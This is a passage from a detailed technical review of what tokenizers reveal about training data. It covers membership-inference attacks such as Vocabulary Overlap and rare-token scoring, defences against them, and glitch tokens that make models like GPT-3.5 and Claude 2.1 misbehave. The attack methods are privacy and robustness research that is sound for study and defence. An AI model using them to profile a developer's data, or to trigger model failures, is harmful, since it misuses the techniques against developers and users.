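### The gap between the tokenizer's corpus and the model's

All of these methods estimate what data the tokenizer was trained on, but most people who use them want to know what the model was trained on. The two can differ widely. For Llama, Meta reported that the model's data was 4.5 per cent books, 4.5 per cent code from GitHub and 82 per cent web text. Hayase and colleagues estimate that the tokenizer's data was 23 per cent books, 19 per cent code and 11 per cent English web text, and they conclude that Meta probably trained the tokenizer on a different mix.

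The books figure is weak evidence for this, given the doubts about domains. The code figure is stronger evidence, because code looks so unlike prose that an error of 15 points would be surprising. A separate measurement also supports the reported mix. *LLMSurgeon* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) estimates the mix of a model's training data by classifying passages the model generates and correcting for the classifier's known mistakes. For the smallest Llama model, its estimate overlapped with Meta's figures by 95 per cent, so the estimated share of books can be at most about 9 per cent, far below the 23 per cent estimated from the tokenizer.

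This does not necessarily contradict Tong and colleagues, who list Llama among the models whose tokenizers were trained on the models' own data. A developer can train the tokenizer and the model on the same collections but in different proportions. The tokenizer would then still be evidence of which collections the developer used, but would be misleading about how much of each went into the model.

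Developers often have a reason to train a tokenizer on a different mix of data from the model. Meta built Llama 3's tokenizer by copying 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5's and adding about 28,000 of its own, mainly to handle more languages. Hayase and colleagues estimate that 48 per cent of the text behind the added merges was in languages other than English. Meta reported just over 5 per cent for the model's training data. An analysis of the whole merge list would mostly measure OpenAI's corpus. The same problem affects Qwen and GLM-4, whose developers also started from an OpenAI vocabulary, according to Zhang and colleagues' pollution study.

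Even when a developer trains the tokenizer and the model on the same text, the model can end up reading a different mix of languages. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which the software that packs documents into fixed-length training sequences discarded 30 to 44 per cent of the text, and more from some languages than others. With tokenizers trained on a balanced mix, the share of Chinese was up to 38 per cent higher than planned, and the share of Hungarian up to 23 per cent lower. With an English-only tokenizer, Tamil lost 41 per cent of its share. Even an exact estimate of the planned mix would have misstated the mix the model read by those amounts.

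Someone who can query a model or download its weights has more direct evidence. Besides the generated-text method, *WARP* (2026) describes a way to estimate domain proportions from the weights. These methods also have limits. Luo and colleagues saw their overlap for Llama fall from 95 to 42 per cent when they treated Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, and C4, a filtered subset of it, as separate categories. They also warn that training a model to be a chat assistant may distort its output. A tokenizer avoids that distortion, but it is only evidence about the corpus it was trained on, which is different from the model's.

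### Who is harmed

The developer has the most to lose, because choosing a data mix takes expensive experiments and a competitor could learn part of the result with a day's computing. Hayase and colleagues regard a tokenizer as an early sign of a developer's priorities, because developers often design it with future models in mind. A heavy investment in Arabic, for example, might show up in the merge list before the company announced an Arabic product. But the competitor would learn only the rough proportions of broad categories, not how the developer selected, cleaned or ordered the text for training.

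The estimated proportions pose little direct risk to the people whose writing is in the corpus, since they identify nobody. An attacker could use them to choose which kinds of text to test for membership. Luo and colleagues also raise the concern that methods of this type could point attackers to subjects a model has seen little of. To find out whether a model has seen little of a particular language, an attacker could more easily ask it a few questions in that language.

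Auditors use the same calculation to find neglected languages or badly cleaned data when a developer discloses neither. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, lists fairness analysis and safety assessment among the uses of such methods. The polluted Chinese tokens are the best example so far, because outsiders found a fault in a commercial product by reading a public file. The estimates for books would be a poor basis for a copyright complaint, because their accuracy is in doubt and the sample that Hayase and colleagues used to represent books includes Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly out-of-copyright works.

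An auditor also has to trust that the developer did not choose the tokenizer's training text to mislead auditors. A company could train its tokenizer on a large share of text in a neglected language and then train the model on very little of it. Its merge list would look the same as that of a company that had used a large share for both, so the auditor would have to test the model to tell them apart.

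## Whether a tokenizer reveals that a particular dataset was used

Membership inference means deciding whether a given dataset was part of a training corpus. A publisher that suspects a company of training on its articles needs this because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a mixture estimate gives only coarse shares for languages, domains or sources. Researchers usually attempt membership inference by querying the model, for instance by checking whether it predicts a passage unusually well. Two teams have tried it with the tokenizer alone, treating each website as one dataset.

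Tokenizers suit this question because researchers can test an attack on them fairly. A fair test needs at least one system whose training data is known, and preferably many, some trained with the dataset and some without it. Training large language models for this costs too much, so most researchers use models that someone else trained. Tong and colleagues note that researchers may then label a text as absent when the corpus contained a copy, that the texts inside and outside the corpus may differ in some other way, such as their date, and that the models available for study are often much smaller than commercial ones.

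Tong and colleagues trained a tokenizer with 200,000 tokens in about a minute and a half. At that speed, an attacker can train dozens of "shadow tokenizers" on known data to learn how a dataset's presence changes the vocabulary.

### How one website can change a vocabulary

Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, explain the attacks with a simple model in which a string becomes a token if it occurs often enough in the training corpus. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 occurrences, and a cookery website repeats its founder's surname 300 times. Whether the surname is evidence of the website's use depends on how often it occurs in the rest of the corpus.

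| Occurrences elsewhere | Total with the website | Token without the website? | Token with the website? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 50,300 | Yes | Yes |
| 800 | 1,100 | No | Yes |
| 100 | 400 | No | No |

A surname helps the attacker infer whether the tokenizer was trained on the website's data only if it becomes a token with that data but not without it. Common surnames become tokens either way, and very rare ones do not become tokens even when the data is included.

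The attacker has to estimate the surname's count in the rest of the corpus from other web text. Suppose the attacker considers every count from 600 to 1,100 equally likely. Without the website, the surname becomes a token only if that count is at least 1,000, which has a probability of 20 per cent. With the website, 700 is enough, and the probability is 80 per cent. Finding the surname in the vocabulary therefore multiplies the odds of membership by four, and not finding it divides them by four. Finding three such strings would multiply the odds by 64 if they were independent.

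Jain and colleagues show that, if tokens are independent, the best possible test based on which tokens exist adds up the logarithms of these ratios. Tokens that are frequent in the website and rare elsewhere contribute the most. Real tokens are not independent, because they compete for a fixed number of places in the vocabulary and each merge changes the counts for later ones. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their proof therefore applies only to the simplified model, not to BPE itself.

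### Five attacks with known answers

Tong and colleagues tested five attacks on their collection of 4,133 websites, whose 1,681,296 pages come from C4. They trained target tokenizers on a random half of the websites and asked each attack to say which half a website came from. To check that the halves did not differ in some obvious way, they trained a classifier to separate them by their words alone. Its AUC was 0.513, close to guessing. (AUC is the chance that a test scores a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

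Vocabulary Overlap, the most successful attack, uses 96 shadow tokenizers. The attacker trains each one on a random half of the websites, so about half of them are trained on any given website. To test a website, the attacker sorts the vocabularies into those trained with it and those trained without it, then discards every token that appears in both groups. The attacker measures how many of the remaining tokens the target tokenizer shares with each group, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of tokens two vocabularies have in common divided by the number that appear in either. If the target overlaps more with the vocabularies trained on the website, the website was probably in the target's training data.

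Frequency Estimation needs only one shadow tokenizer. For each of the rarer tokens in the target's vocabulary, the attacker estimates what share of its occurrences come from the website and multiplies that share by a measure of the token's rarity. The attacker infers rarity from the token's position in the merge order, using a curve fitted to the shadow tokenizer. The website's score depends on its highest-scoring token, because one token that would be very unlikely to exist without the website is enough evidence that the website was used.

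The other three attacks are weaker. Naive Bayes combines the websites' shares over tens of thousands of late merges without weighting them by rarity. Compression Rate assumes that a tokenizer encodes the websites it was trained on more compactly than others. Merge Similarity compares the target's merge order with that of shadow tokenizers trained with and without the website.

| Attack | AUC, 80,000 tokens | AUC, 200,000 tokens | Members found at a 1% false-positive rate, 200,000 tokens |
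|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary Overlap | 0.693 | 0.771 | 34.6% |
| Frequency Estimation | 0.610 | 0.740 | 27.9% |
| Naive Bayes (best version) | 0.543 | 0.572 | 10.7% |
| Compression Rate | 0.507 | 0.509 | 0.8% |
| Merge Similarity | 0.493 | 0.495 | 0.9% |

For the last column, the attacker sets the threshold so that only 1 per cent of non-members pass it. Guessing would find 1 per cent of the members, while Vocabulary Overlap finds about a third. Its AUC is still far from 1, so the attack identifies some websites with few false positives but does little better than guessing on many others.

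Mixture estimates depend on merge order, but Merge Similarity fails here because one website among about 2,000 hardly changes which pairs are most common overall. The website can push a rare string over the threshold for entering the vocabulary, but the string's presence there already captures that effect.

The best attacks improve as the vocabulary grows. A larger vocabulary contains rarer strings, which are more likely to have been included because of one website. Developers have been enlarging vocabularies to compress text better, and Tong and colleagues warn that this makes tokenizers more vulnerable.

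They also report that the two best attacks find nearly 10 per cent of members at a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent. This claim is too precise for the test, which had only about 2,067 non-member websites. A single false positive would give a rate of about 0.05 per cent. The attacks found those members before producing any false positives, but a much larger test would be needed to establish a rate of 0.01 per cent.

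Larger websites were easier to detect. At 200,000 tokens, Vocabulary Overlap had an AUC of 0.747 for websites with fewer than 400 pages, 0.808 for those with 400 to 800, and 0.882 for those with 800 to 1,200. The detection rates for the largest group are all multiples of 1.25 per cent, which suggests that it had only 80 members, so its score is less certain than the others.

Tong and colleagues tested the attacks on single documents only in an artificial case. They inserted a made-up string 40 times into one document, and the two best attacks detected the document perfectly. An author could plant such a string, but few ordinary documents repeat a string that nobody else uses. In this benchmark, just 40 occurrences in about 840,000 pages were enough to get the string into the vocabulary.

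### Counting rare tokens

Jain and colleagues use the threshold model to design a more accurate attack. They encode the website with the target tokenizer and measure what fraction of its tokens are rare, meaning found in few of the shadow vocabularies. Some websites use so many odd words that they produce rare tokens with any tokenizer. To correct for this, they also encode the website with shadow tokenizers that were not trained on it and subtract the average fraction of rare tokens those produce. If 0.4 per cent of the website's tokens are rare with the target tokenizer and an average of 0.1 per cent are rare with those shadow tokenizers, the difference is 0.3 percentage points.

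The final score combines three differences of this kind, each converted to a common scale. The fraction of tokens found in at most one shadow vocabulary has a weight of 3, the average rarity of the website's tokens a weight of 1, and the rarity of its rarest token a weight of 0.5.

| Vocabulary size | AUC, rare-token method | AUC, Vocabulary Overlap | Members found at 1%, rare-token method | Members found at 1%, Vocabulary Overlap |
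|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 0.750 | 0.693 | 23.5% | 26.8% |
| 110,000 | 0.788 | 0.718 | 25.6% | 28.8% |
| 140,000 | 0.816 | 0.736 | 27.0% | 29.7% |
| 170,000 | 0.848 | 0.761 | 32.8% | 32.5% |
| 200,000 | 0.875 | 0.771 | 36.8% | 34.6% |

The rare-token method ranks websites better than Vocabulary Overlap at every vocabulary size, but at a 1 per cent false-positive rate it finds fewer of the websites that were used when the vocabulary has 140,000 tokens or fewer. Jain and colleagues explain that the most confident detections depend on nearly unique tokens, and small vocabularies contain few of them. For someone who wants to accuse a company of using a website, avoiding false accusations matters more than the overall ranking, and at that false-positive rate the rare-token method is only slightly better even with 200,000 tokens.

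The comparison also combines results from two teams, because Jain and colleagues took the Vocabulary Overlap figures from the earlier paper instead of running that attack themselves. They rebuilt the benchmark and checked it by repeating Compression Rate, the attack that needs the least computation, which gave an AUC of 0.515 against the published 0.507. This is a reasonable check of the data, but an attack that performs at chance would score about the same on many other datasets. Tong and colleagues published their work at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026, while the rare-token paper is a preprint.

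The new method needs at most 20 shadow tokenizers instead of 96. Based on Tong and colleagues' figures, this would cut training time from two and a quarter hours to less than half an hour. That makes little difference at this scale, but would matter more to an attacker who had to train each shadow tokenizer on a much larger corpus.

Jain and colleagues also searched for evidence in other properties of the vocabulary. Attacks based on merge order, or on which tokens were built from which, performed close to chance. The only other signal they found was which tokens occur together. It had an AUC of 0.574 by itself and raised the combined score by 0.008. These results support their view that most of the evidence is in rare tokens, but they don't rule out a better method.

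### Commercial tokenizers

Nobody has shown that these attacks work on a commercial tokenizer, because outsiders do not know which websites its developer used. Tong and colleagues instead compared the first 120,000 tokens of several commercial vocabularies. The most similar pair, DeepSeek-R1's and Llama 3's, had a Jaccard index of 0.385, so they shared about 67,000 tokens and each had about 53,000 that the other lacked. Tong and colleagues conclude that commercial tokenizers contain the kind of distinctive tokens their attacks need.

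Comparing two companies' vocabularies can show that they differ, but it gives no reason to attribute any of the differences to a single website. In the attacks, a token is distinctive if it appears only when a particular website is in the corpus. Two companies' vocabularies can differ for many other reasons, such as the share of Chinese in the corpus or the rules for splitting text.

A more direct example is the token "davidjl" in OpenAI's tokenizers, which Tong and colleagues trace to a Reddit user's data. The threshold model implies that the string was frequent in OpenAI's tokenizer corpus, and Reddit is a plausible source. But the token shows only that the string was frequent, not whether it came from Reddit's own pages or from copies on other websites. This difference would matter to a court deciding whether a company had taken text from Reddit.

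Tong and colleagues cite Reddit's 2025 lawsuit against Anthropic as a reason to study whether a dataset was used in training. An outsider could not use these attacks on Anthropic's current models, since the company withholds their tokenizers. Even with a public tokenizer, a positive result would show only that the website was in the tokenizer's training data, which may differ from the model's training data.

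### Conditions for a real attack

Both teams assume that the attacker can copy the developer's training procedure. The released files let the attacker reproduce much of it, but they do not record how the developer cleaned or sampled the text. The procedure would be harder to copy if the developer built the vocabulary in stages, as Meta did for Llama 3.

The attacker also needs text similar to the developer's. Tong and colleagues tested this by training target tokenizers on the Pile and shadow tokenizers on C4. Vocabulary Overlap had an AUC of 0.757, only slightly below its main result. At a 1 per cent false-positive rate, however, it found 21 per cent of members, down from 34.6 per cent, and Frequency Estimation found 13 per cent, down from 27.9 per cent. The attacks still work with imperfect data, but confident detections fall the most. Both datasets are mostly English, and a real developer's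 mix of languages and code could differ more from the attacker's.

The training method matters less. Against Unigram tokenizers, Vocabulary Overlap had an AUC of 0.762 and Frequency Estimation 0.764. This is probably because both training methods favour frequent strings, so a website can help its own strings end up in the vocabulary under either. Tong and colleagues suggest instead that Unigram also merges the most frequent strings, but Unigram deletes tokens rather than merging them.

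The size of the corpus is probably a bigger obstacle, and neither team varied it. Their target tokenizers were trained on about 840,000 pages. A commercial developer is likely to use far more text without enlarging the vocabulary in proportion, so a string would need many more occurrences to become a token. If the corpus in the cookery example grew a hundredfold with the same mix of text, the threshold would rise to about 100,000 and the surname's count elsewhere to 80,000. The website would still contribute only 300 occurrences, and the surname would fall short of the threshold with or without them. A very large forum or newspaper archive might contribute enough to be detectable, but the benchmark probably exaggerates what an attacker could learn about a website of a few hundred pages.

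Finally, half of the websites in the benchmark were members, but members could be much rarer in a real search. If an attacker checked 10,000 obscure websites, of which 100 were in the corpus, then at the rates for Vocabulary Overlap, the attack would correctly flag about 35 of the 100 and wrongly flag 99 of the other 9,900. Only about a quarter of the flagged websites would be members. A flag would be stronger evidence against a developer already known to have crawled most of the web.

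### Changes to tokenizer training

The two teams studied four ways a developer can try to remove this evidence before publishing its tokenizer. Jain and colleagues also tested each defence against an attacker who knows about it and adapts. This test is more useful because a defence may defeat one attack but leave the evidence in another form.

| Defence | AUC against the best adaptive attack, 200,000 tokens | Cost |
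|---|---|---|
| Minimum count of 64 | 0.761 | 0.5 to 1.1% worse compression |
| Minimum count of 256 | About 0.591 | About 115,000 tokens lost |
| Targeted removal | 0.694 | 0.27% worse compression |
| Randomised merges | 0.710 to 0.712 | No comparable figure |
| Bounded contributions | 0.725 | 1.2% worse compression, measured at 12,000 tokens |

A minimum count removes every token that occurs fewer than a chosen number of times in the training corpus. In Tong and colleagues' tests at 200,000 tokens, a minimum of 64 reduced the AUC of Vocabulary Overlap from 0.771 to 0.717. The share of members it found at a 1 per cent false-positive rate fell from 34.6 to 26.5 per cent. For websites with 800 to 1,200 pages, the AUC was still 0.797.

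Tong and colleagues stress that this makes the tokenizer less efficient, but the loss is small. On their four sets of test text, which cover English, code, several languages and science questions, the average token held 0.5 to 1.1 per cent fewer bytes. The filter also works better than training a smaller vocabulary. An unfiltered tokenizer with 140,000 tokens had a higher AUC, 0.736, and compressed all four sets less well. A developer could therefore adopt the filter as a precaution with little loss of efficiency, without expecting it to protect large websites.

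A much stricter minimum, 256, brought the adaptive AUC down to about 0.591, the closest any defence came to guessing at this size, but it also removed more than half of the vocabulary. Jain and colleagues do not report how much longer tokenized texts became.

Targeted removal deletes the tokens that most clearly point to particular members. It reduced the original rare-token attack to an AUC of 0.548, almost guessing. With new weights, the attack recovered to 0.653, and a different attack that detects the damage caused by the removal reached 0.694. For example, if the developer deletes a token for the founder's surname, the tokenizer has to split the surname into several pieces wherever it occurs. The cookery website uses the surname constantly, so its text needs noticeably more tokens than the text of a website that never relied on a deleted token.

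Randomised merges make the training less predictable. At each step, the program picks a pair to merge at random, with a probability proportional to e^(λn), where n is the pair's count and λ is a number the developer chooses. With λ at 0.1, a pair that occurs 1,010 times is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked as one that occurs 1,000 times. A smaller λ makes the choice more random. Tong and colleagues found that randomising merges reduced the attacks' success substantially only when it made compression much worse.

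Jain and colleagues found that the adaptive AUC barely changed as they varied the amount of randomness. They say this is because merge order carries little evidence of membership. This explanation is incomplete, because randomising which pair to merge can also change which strings enter the vocabulary before it is full. It would explain their results only if the randomness was too mild to change those strings often.

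Bounded contributions limit how much any one website can add to a pair's count. With a limit of 1, the cookery website would raise the surname's count from 800 to 801 instead of 1,100. Bounding contributions worked well for a small vocabulary of 12,000 tokens, where the AUC was 0.523, but less well for 200,000 tokens, where it was 0.725. This is probably because a large vocabulary has room for strings that only a few websites use. If each website counts once and three are enough to create a token, a single website can still determine whether that token is created.

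### Defended tokenizers with higher scores

The effect of these defences is hard to measure because Jain and colleagues' results are inconsistent. With the minimum-count filter, nine of the fifteen results on defended tokenizers are higher than the result on the undefended tokenizer of the same size, and one is equal. Jain and colleagues do not comment on this.

| Vocabulary size before filtering | No filter | Minimum 32 | Minimum 48 | Minimum 64 |
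|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 0.750 | 0.823 | 0.825 | 0.822 |
| 110,000 | 0.788 | 0.860 | 0.843 | 0.788 |
| 140,000 | 0.816 | 0.880 | 0.825 | 0.770 |
| 170,000 | 0.848 | 0.878 | 0.822 | 0.768 |
| 200,000 | 0.875 | 0.877 | 0.820 | 0.768 |

The most likely explanation is that the attack changed as well as the tokenizer. Jain and colleagues used fixed weights on undefended tokenizers but chose new weights for the defended ones, tuning them on part of the data and testing them on the rest. With a minimum of 64 at 200,000 tokens, re-tuning raised the attack's AUC from 0.609 to 0.768.

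The row for 80,000 tokens supports this explanation. Tong and colleagues found that the filter changed the compression of a tokenizer of that size by at most 0.002 bytes per token, so the filtered and unfiltered versions encode most text almost identically. It would be strange if the filter alone raised the AUC by more than 0.07. The fixed weights rely heavily on nearly unique tokens, so they probably work poorly with a small vocabulary.

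Re-tuning may not be the whole explanation, however. A filter can in principle reveal something new, because it depends on exact counts in the training corpus that an unfiltered vocabulary does not reveal. Separating the two effects would require re-tuning the attack on undefended tokenizers too, and Jain and colleagues report no such test. Until someone does this, the undefended scores are best read as underestimates, and the difference between the defended and undefended scores does not show how much the filter protects.

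Other settings seem to have varied as well. In the experiment on targeted removal, the undefended AUC is 0.822 instead of 0.875. With a minimum of 64, the overall AUC at 140,000 tokens is 0.770, but the scores for small, medium and large websites are all higher, from 0.816 to 0.881. Randomised merges and bounded contributions have no matching undefended scores. Their AUCs of about 0.71 and 0.725 show that an attacker can still learn something, but without that comparison it is unclear whether either defence usefully reduces the attack's success.

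The filter's benefit is clearer at a low false-positive rate. At 1 per cent, the re-tuned rare-token attack found only 13 to 16 per cent of members on filtered tokenizers, compared with 22 to 31 per cent for the older Vocabulary Overlap attack. The filter removes many of the nearly unique tokens that the rare-token attack relies on for its most confident detections. An attacker who wanted to avoid false accusations would do better with Vocabulary Overlap.

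### Differential privacy

None of these four defences comes with a mathematical guarantee. Differential privacy can provide one by adding enough random noise during training to limit the influence of any single example. A parameter called ε sets the limit. Apart from a very small chance of failure, seeing the result can multiply an attacker's odds that an example was included by at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger protection. Jain and colleagues did not test differential privacy on tokenizers, and Tong and colleagues say that their randomised merges do not provide the guarantee for a whole dataset.

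Ponomareva, Bastings and Vassilvitskii (2022), in *Training Text-to-Text Transformers with Privacy Guarantees*, built a differentially private tokenizer for T5. They added random noise to the count of every word in the corpus, dropped the words whose noisy counts fell below a threshold, and ran the ordinary Unigram training on the rest. At the strictest setting, an ε of 0.17, the threshold removed 88.6 per cent of the distinct words in C4.

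The loss of so many words did not damage the model. Its average score on a standard set of language tasks was 89.1, compared with 88.2 with the ordinary tokenizer, a difference within the normal variation between runs. Its accuracy at filling in missing text rose from 56.4 to 69.1 per cent, which Ponomareva and colleagues attribute to the removal of misspellings and other junk. Part of the rise may have occurred because the new tokens were easier to guess, as accuracy was 76.5 per cent with a tokenizer that used single characters.

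Such a tokenizer would probably resist attacks that infer whether a website was in the training data, since most strings peculiar to one website would fall below the threshold. But the formal guarantee covers only a single training example. An ε of 0.17 limits the change in the odds for one example to a factor of about 1.2. ε grows in proportion to the number of examples, so a website with 400 pages would have an ε of at least 68, and the limit would be a factor of at least e^68, which is too large to guarantee any protection in practice. The real leakage could be far smaller than this limit, but no one has measured it. Ponomareva and colleagues tested only whether the finished model repeated its training text. When only the tokenizer was private, the share of often-repeated passages that the model reproduced exactly fell from 2.2 to 1.4 per cent.

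A guarantee for whole websites would require much more noise, because one website can change many counts by large amounts. Capping each website's contribution first would reduce the noise needed, so capping might be more useful as part of a private method than alone. BPE is also hard to train privately. *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning* (2022) explains that training a tokenizer requires counts for an enormous number of possible strings, and that private methods for finding the frequent ones use up a large share of the total privacy allowance. Ponomareva and colleagues avoided this by adding noise to word counts before training.

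SentencePiece, a widely used program for training tokenizers, has a differential privacy option, but according to *The training options for the spm_train*, it is off by default and works only with Unigram. A developer that uses BPE would have to adapt the method.

Even developers who train a model with formal privacy guarantees may not extend them to the tokenizer. Google trained VaultGemma, an open model with a billion parameters, using differential privacy (ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens), and found no sign that it had memorised its training text. But *VaultGemma* (2025) describes its tokenizer as the same "non-private tokenizer" that Google used for Gemma 1, Gemma 2 and Gemini. The guarantee applies to the training of the model's weights, so it does not limit what an attacker could infer from the tokenizer's vocabulary.

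## Vocabulary entries the model barely learned

A string that one website repeats can enter a tokenizer's vocabulary even if the model's training data contains almost none of that website. The result is an under-trained token, a vocabulary entry that appears rarely or never in the training data. Training hardly adjusts the token's row in the embedding table, so the model may mishandle text that contains the token. When the token causes odd behaviour, researchers call it a glitch token.

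The tokenizer splits most rare words into common pieces, as it split "tiktoken" into three. The model has learned those pieces from other words, so most rare words are not under-trained tokens. Developers often leave special tokens untrained on purpose, as spares for later use. Land and Bartolo counted 1,542 untrained special tokens in Jamba, a model from the company AI21. Some other entries are unreachable, meaning the tokenizer never produces them from any text. They waste space, but a user cannot trigger them by typing. Command R, a model from Land and Bartolo's employer, Cohere, had over 1,400 unreachable emoji tokens.

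### How they arise

The best-known glitch token is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a username in GPT-2's vocabulary. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Cooper and Watkins, 2023) reported a set of tokens that made GPT-2 and GPT-3 fail in previously undocumented ways. Many of them made GPT-3 give different replies to the same prompt at temperature 0, where the model should always choose the most likely next token.

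The main cause of under-trained tokens is a mismatch between the tokenizer's training text and the model's. Using a strict test described below, Land and Bartolo confirmed 67 such tokens in the largest GPT-2 model. GPT-J and Phi-2, which use the same tokenizer but were trained on different text, had 200 and 103. The test identified SolidGoldMagikarp as under-trained in both models, but not in GPT-2. GPT-NeoX, whose developers trained the tokenizer and the model on the same collection, had only 10, while OLMo, which reuses GPT-NeoX's tokenizer, had 178.

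BPE also creates under-trained tokens without any mismatch, because it keeps every intermediate token in the vocabulary. In the toy corpus of "hug", "pug", "pun", "bun" and "hugs", the token "ug" occurs 20 times when BPE creates it. The merge into "hug" replaces 15 of those occurrences. If the tokenizer then merges "p" and "ug" into "pug", that replaces the other five, and a model trained on this corpus gets no examples of "ug" as a separate token. The new word "bug" still encodes as "b" and "ug", so anyone who types it sends the model a token it was never trained on.

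Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LiteToken*, estimate that such leftovers make up about 10 per cent of some widely used vocabularies. Qwen's includes " includ" and " delet", which appear almost only inside longer tokens. Its token 115,134 is the first three characters of a four-character Chinese idiom, which mean nothing alone, and token 115,135 is the full idiom. Land and Bartolo, who tested only BPE models, expected Unigram tokenizers to have no such fragments. But according to *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* (2025), an earlier study found fragments in both kinds of vocabulary, with a higher proportion in BPE's.

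A single document can also be enough to put such entries in a vocabulary. The developers of StarCoder2, an open model for writing code, published the tokenizer's training data. Land and Bartolo used it to trace several long tokens of run-together Latin filler to one file that demonstrated the maximum length of a variable name in Java. *From Where Words Come* (2026) describes a similar search, in which the researchers trained a code tokenizer and counted the repositories behind each merge. "FHIR" and several longer strings built on it came from one PHP project. Some of these tokens were among the first 5,000 merges, so a developer who checked only the end of the merge list would miss them. Strings of this kind are also what attackers look for in membership attacks.

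Other entries result from faulty text processing. The vocabulary of Yi, a Chinese and English model, contains "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly". Land and Bartolo suspect that the software mishandled the code for a line break, which programmers write as a backslash followed by "n".

### Candidates from the tokenizer alone

With only the public files, an outsider can decode every token to text, encode the text again and compare the IDs. If the ID changes, the token is unreachable. In *GlitchCleaner*, Fan, Li and Li (2026) ran this check on Llama 2's chat model and found 224 unreachable tokens among 32,000. The check doesn't work on tokens that hold only part of a character's bytes, and its result can depend on the software version. Land and Bartolo found over 200 unreachable combinations of spaces and line breaks in OLMo's tokenizer, yet the model had apparently seen many of them in training.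 They traced this mismatch partly to a change in the tokenizer library.

An outsider can also search for long tokens that occur inside even longer ones. Sun and colleagues make this search more precise with a sample of ordinary text, which does not have to be the developer's. For each token, they calculate

R = F₁ / (F₁ + F₂)

where F₁ is how often the token appears by itself and F₂ is how often it appears inside tokens built from it. In the toy corpus, R for "ug" is 5/(5 + 15), or 0.25, after the merge into "hug", and 0 after the merge into "pug". A low R also picks out useful pieces such as "re", so Sun and colleagues check how predictable a token's neighbours are. "Includ" is nearly always followed by one of a few endings, whereas "re" can begin hundreds of words. They flag a token only if R is low and the neighbours on at least one side are predictable.

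Finally, a person can read through the vocabulary for strings that probably came from one source, such as usernames, advertisements and names from computer code. GPT-4o's polluted Chinese tokens are an example.

These methods identify only candidates, because whether a token is under-trained depends on the text the model was trained on. Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B have the same vocabulary, but Land and Bartolo confirmed 3,161 under-trained tokens in the 2B model and 800 in the 7B model.

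### Confirmation with open weights

Land and Bartolo tested 24 open models by looking for unusual rows in their embedding tables. Many models have one table for reading tokens and another for predicting them. Training examples update a row in the reading table only when they contain its token. Developers also commonly apply weight decay, which shrinks values slightly at each training step, so the row of a token that never appears moves towards zero. Land and Bartolo therefore treat the rows with the smallest norm, or overall size, as suspicious.

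Some models use a single table for both purposes. Every training step adjusts all of its rows, because the model must also learn which tokens not to predict. This pushes the rows of unused tokens in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the rows of tokens they know to be unused, such as reserved placeholders, to get a reference row u. They then compare each token's row e with it:

distance = 1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖)

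The distance is 0 when the two rows point the same way, so the tokens with the smallest distances are the candidates.

They then tested the most suspicious 2 per cent of each vocabulary by prompting the model. For each candidate token, they used three prompts that would very likely make the model output the candidate next if it were an ordinary token. Two prompts repeated the candidate many times. The third asked what it meant, after an example whose answer began by quoting the word being defined. They considered a token confirmed as barely learned if the model never gave it a probability of 1 per cent or more.

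| Model | Origin of tokenizer | Tokens tested | Confirmed | Share of tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Same data as the model | 993 | 10 | 1% |
| Llama 2 7B | Meta's own | 639 | 20 | 3% |
| GPT-2 XL | OpenAI's own | 999 | 67 | 7% |
| GPT-J 6B | Borrowed from GPT-2 | 999 | 200 | 20% |
| Llama 3 8B | Extended from OpenAI's | 2,540 | 556 | 22% |
| Gemma 2B | Google's own | 5,117 | 3,161 | 62% |
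| Qwen1.5 32B | Extended from OpenAI's | 2,966 | 2,450 | 83% |

Land and Bartolo report that typically 5 to 50 per cent of the tested tokens were confirmed as under-trained, or 0.1 to 1 per cent of the vocabulary. The second range is partly a product of the method, because only the top 2 per cent of each vocabulary was tested and no model could score above that. The cut-off missed few tokens in OLMo, where testing the whole vocabulary confirmed 191, compared with 175 among the top 2 per cent. It probably missed many more in Qwen1.5 32B, where 83 per cent of the candidates were confirmed as under-trained.

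OLMo's training data is public, so Land and Bartolo could also compare the embedding test's results with how often each token appeared in training. The two matched closely, for common tokens as well as rare ones.

### Candidates for closed models

An outsider cannot inspect a closed model's embeddings, but can take candidates for barely learned tokens from its public tokenizer or from an open model that shares its vocabulary. Land and Bartolo did both, then asked each closed model to copy a list of strings exactly.

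A list of suspect tokens was already available for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because Qwen, Llama 3 and StableLM2 had all built on OpenAI's cl100k_base vocabulary. Every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o mishandled many of these strings. Some models produced different text and then failed to distinguish it from the original, and some repeated text endlessly. GPT-4o has a different vocabulary, but a search of it found new problem tokens, including one that seemed to make the model end its reply.

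To find entries that Claude 2 might have barely learned, researchers searched Anthropic's public tokenizer for fragments such as "TrileptonPatTuple", which is part of "TrileptonPatTupleMC". Some of these confused Claude 2.1, but none affected Claude 3, which used a different tokenizer that Anthropic had not released.

The same test can identify an undisclosed tokenizer. Mistral did not always name the tokenizers of its paid models. Its "medium" model could not repeat strings that are under-trained in Llama 2, which was consistent with earlier signs that Mistral had built it from a Llama 2 model. Land and Bartolo give examples for these closed models instead of counts, so their results show that the problem existed, but not how common it was.

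### Broader tests and much larger counts

Later researchers often define glitch tokens by behaviour alone. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, asked seven models, including GPT-4, to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters. They labelled 7,895 of the 182,517 tokens in three vocabularies (about 4 per cent) as glitch tokens. They give the criterion in one place as failing the repetition task and in another as failing any of the three tasks.

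The count depends heavily on the definition. *GlitchPatch*, an October 2026 preprint by Tang, Qi and colleagues, gives counts under several definitions. The table compares its figures for Llama 3.1 8B with Land and Bartolo's for Llama 3 8B, a closely related model with a vocabulary of the same size.

| Definition | Tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Probability below 1% on all three test prompts (Land and Bartolo) | 556 | 0.4% |
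| Fails to repeat the token | 11,733 | 9.1% |
| Fails to repeat or spell it | 16,579 | 12.9% |
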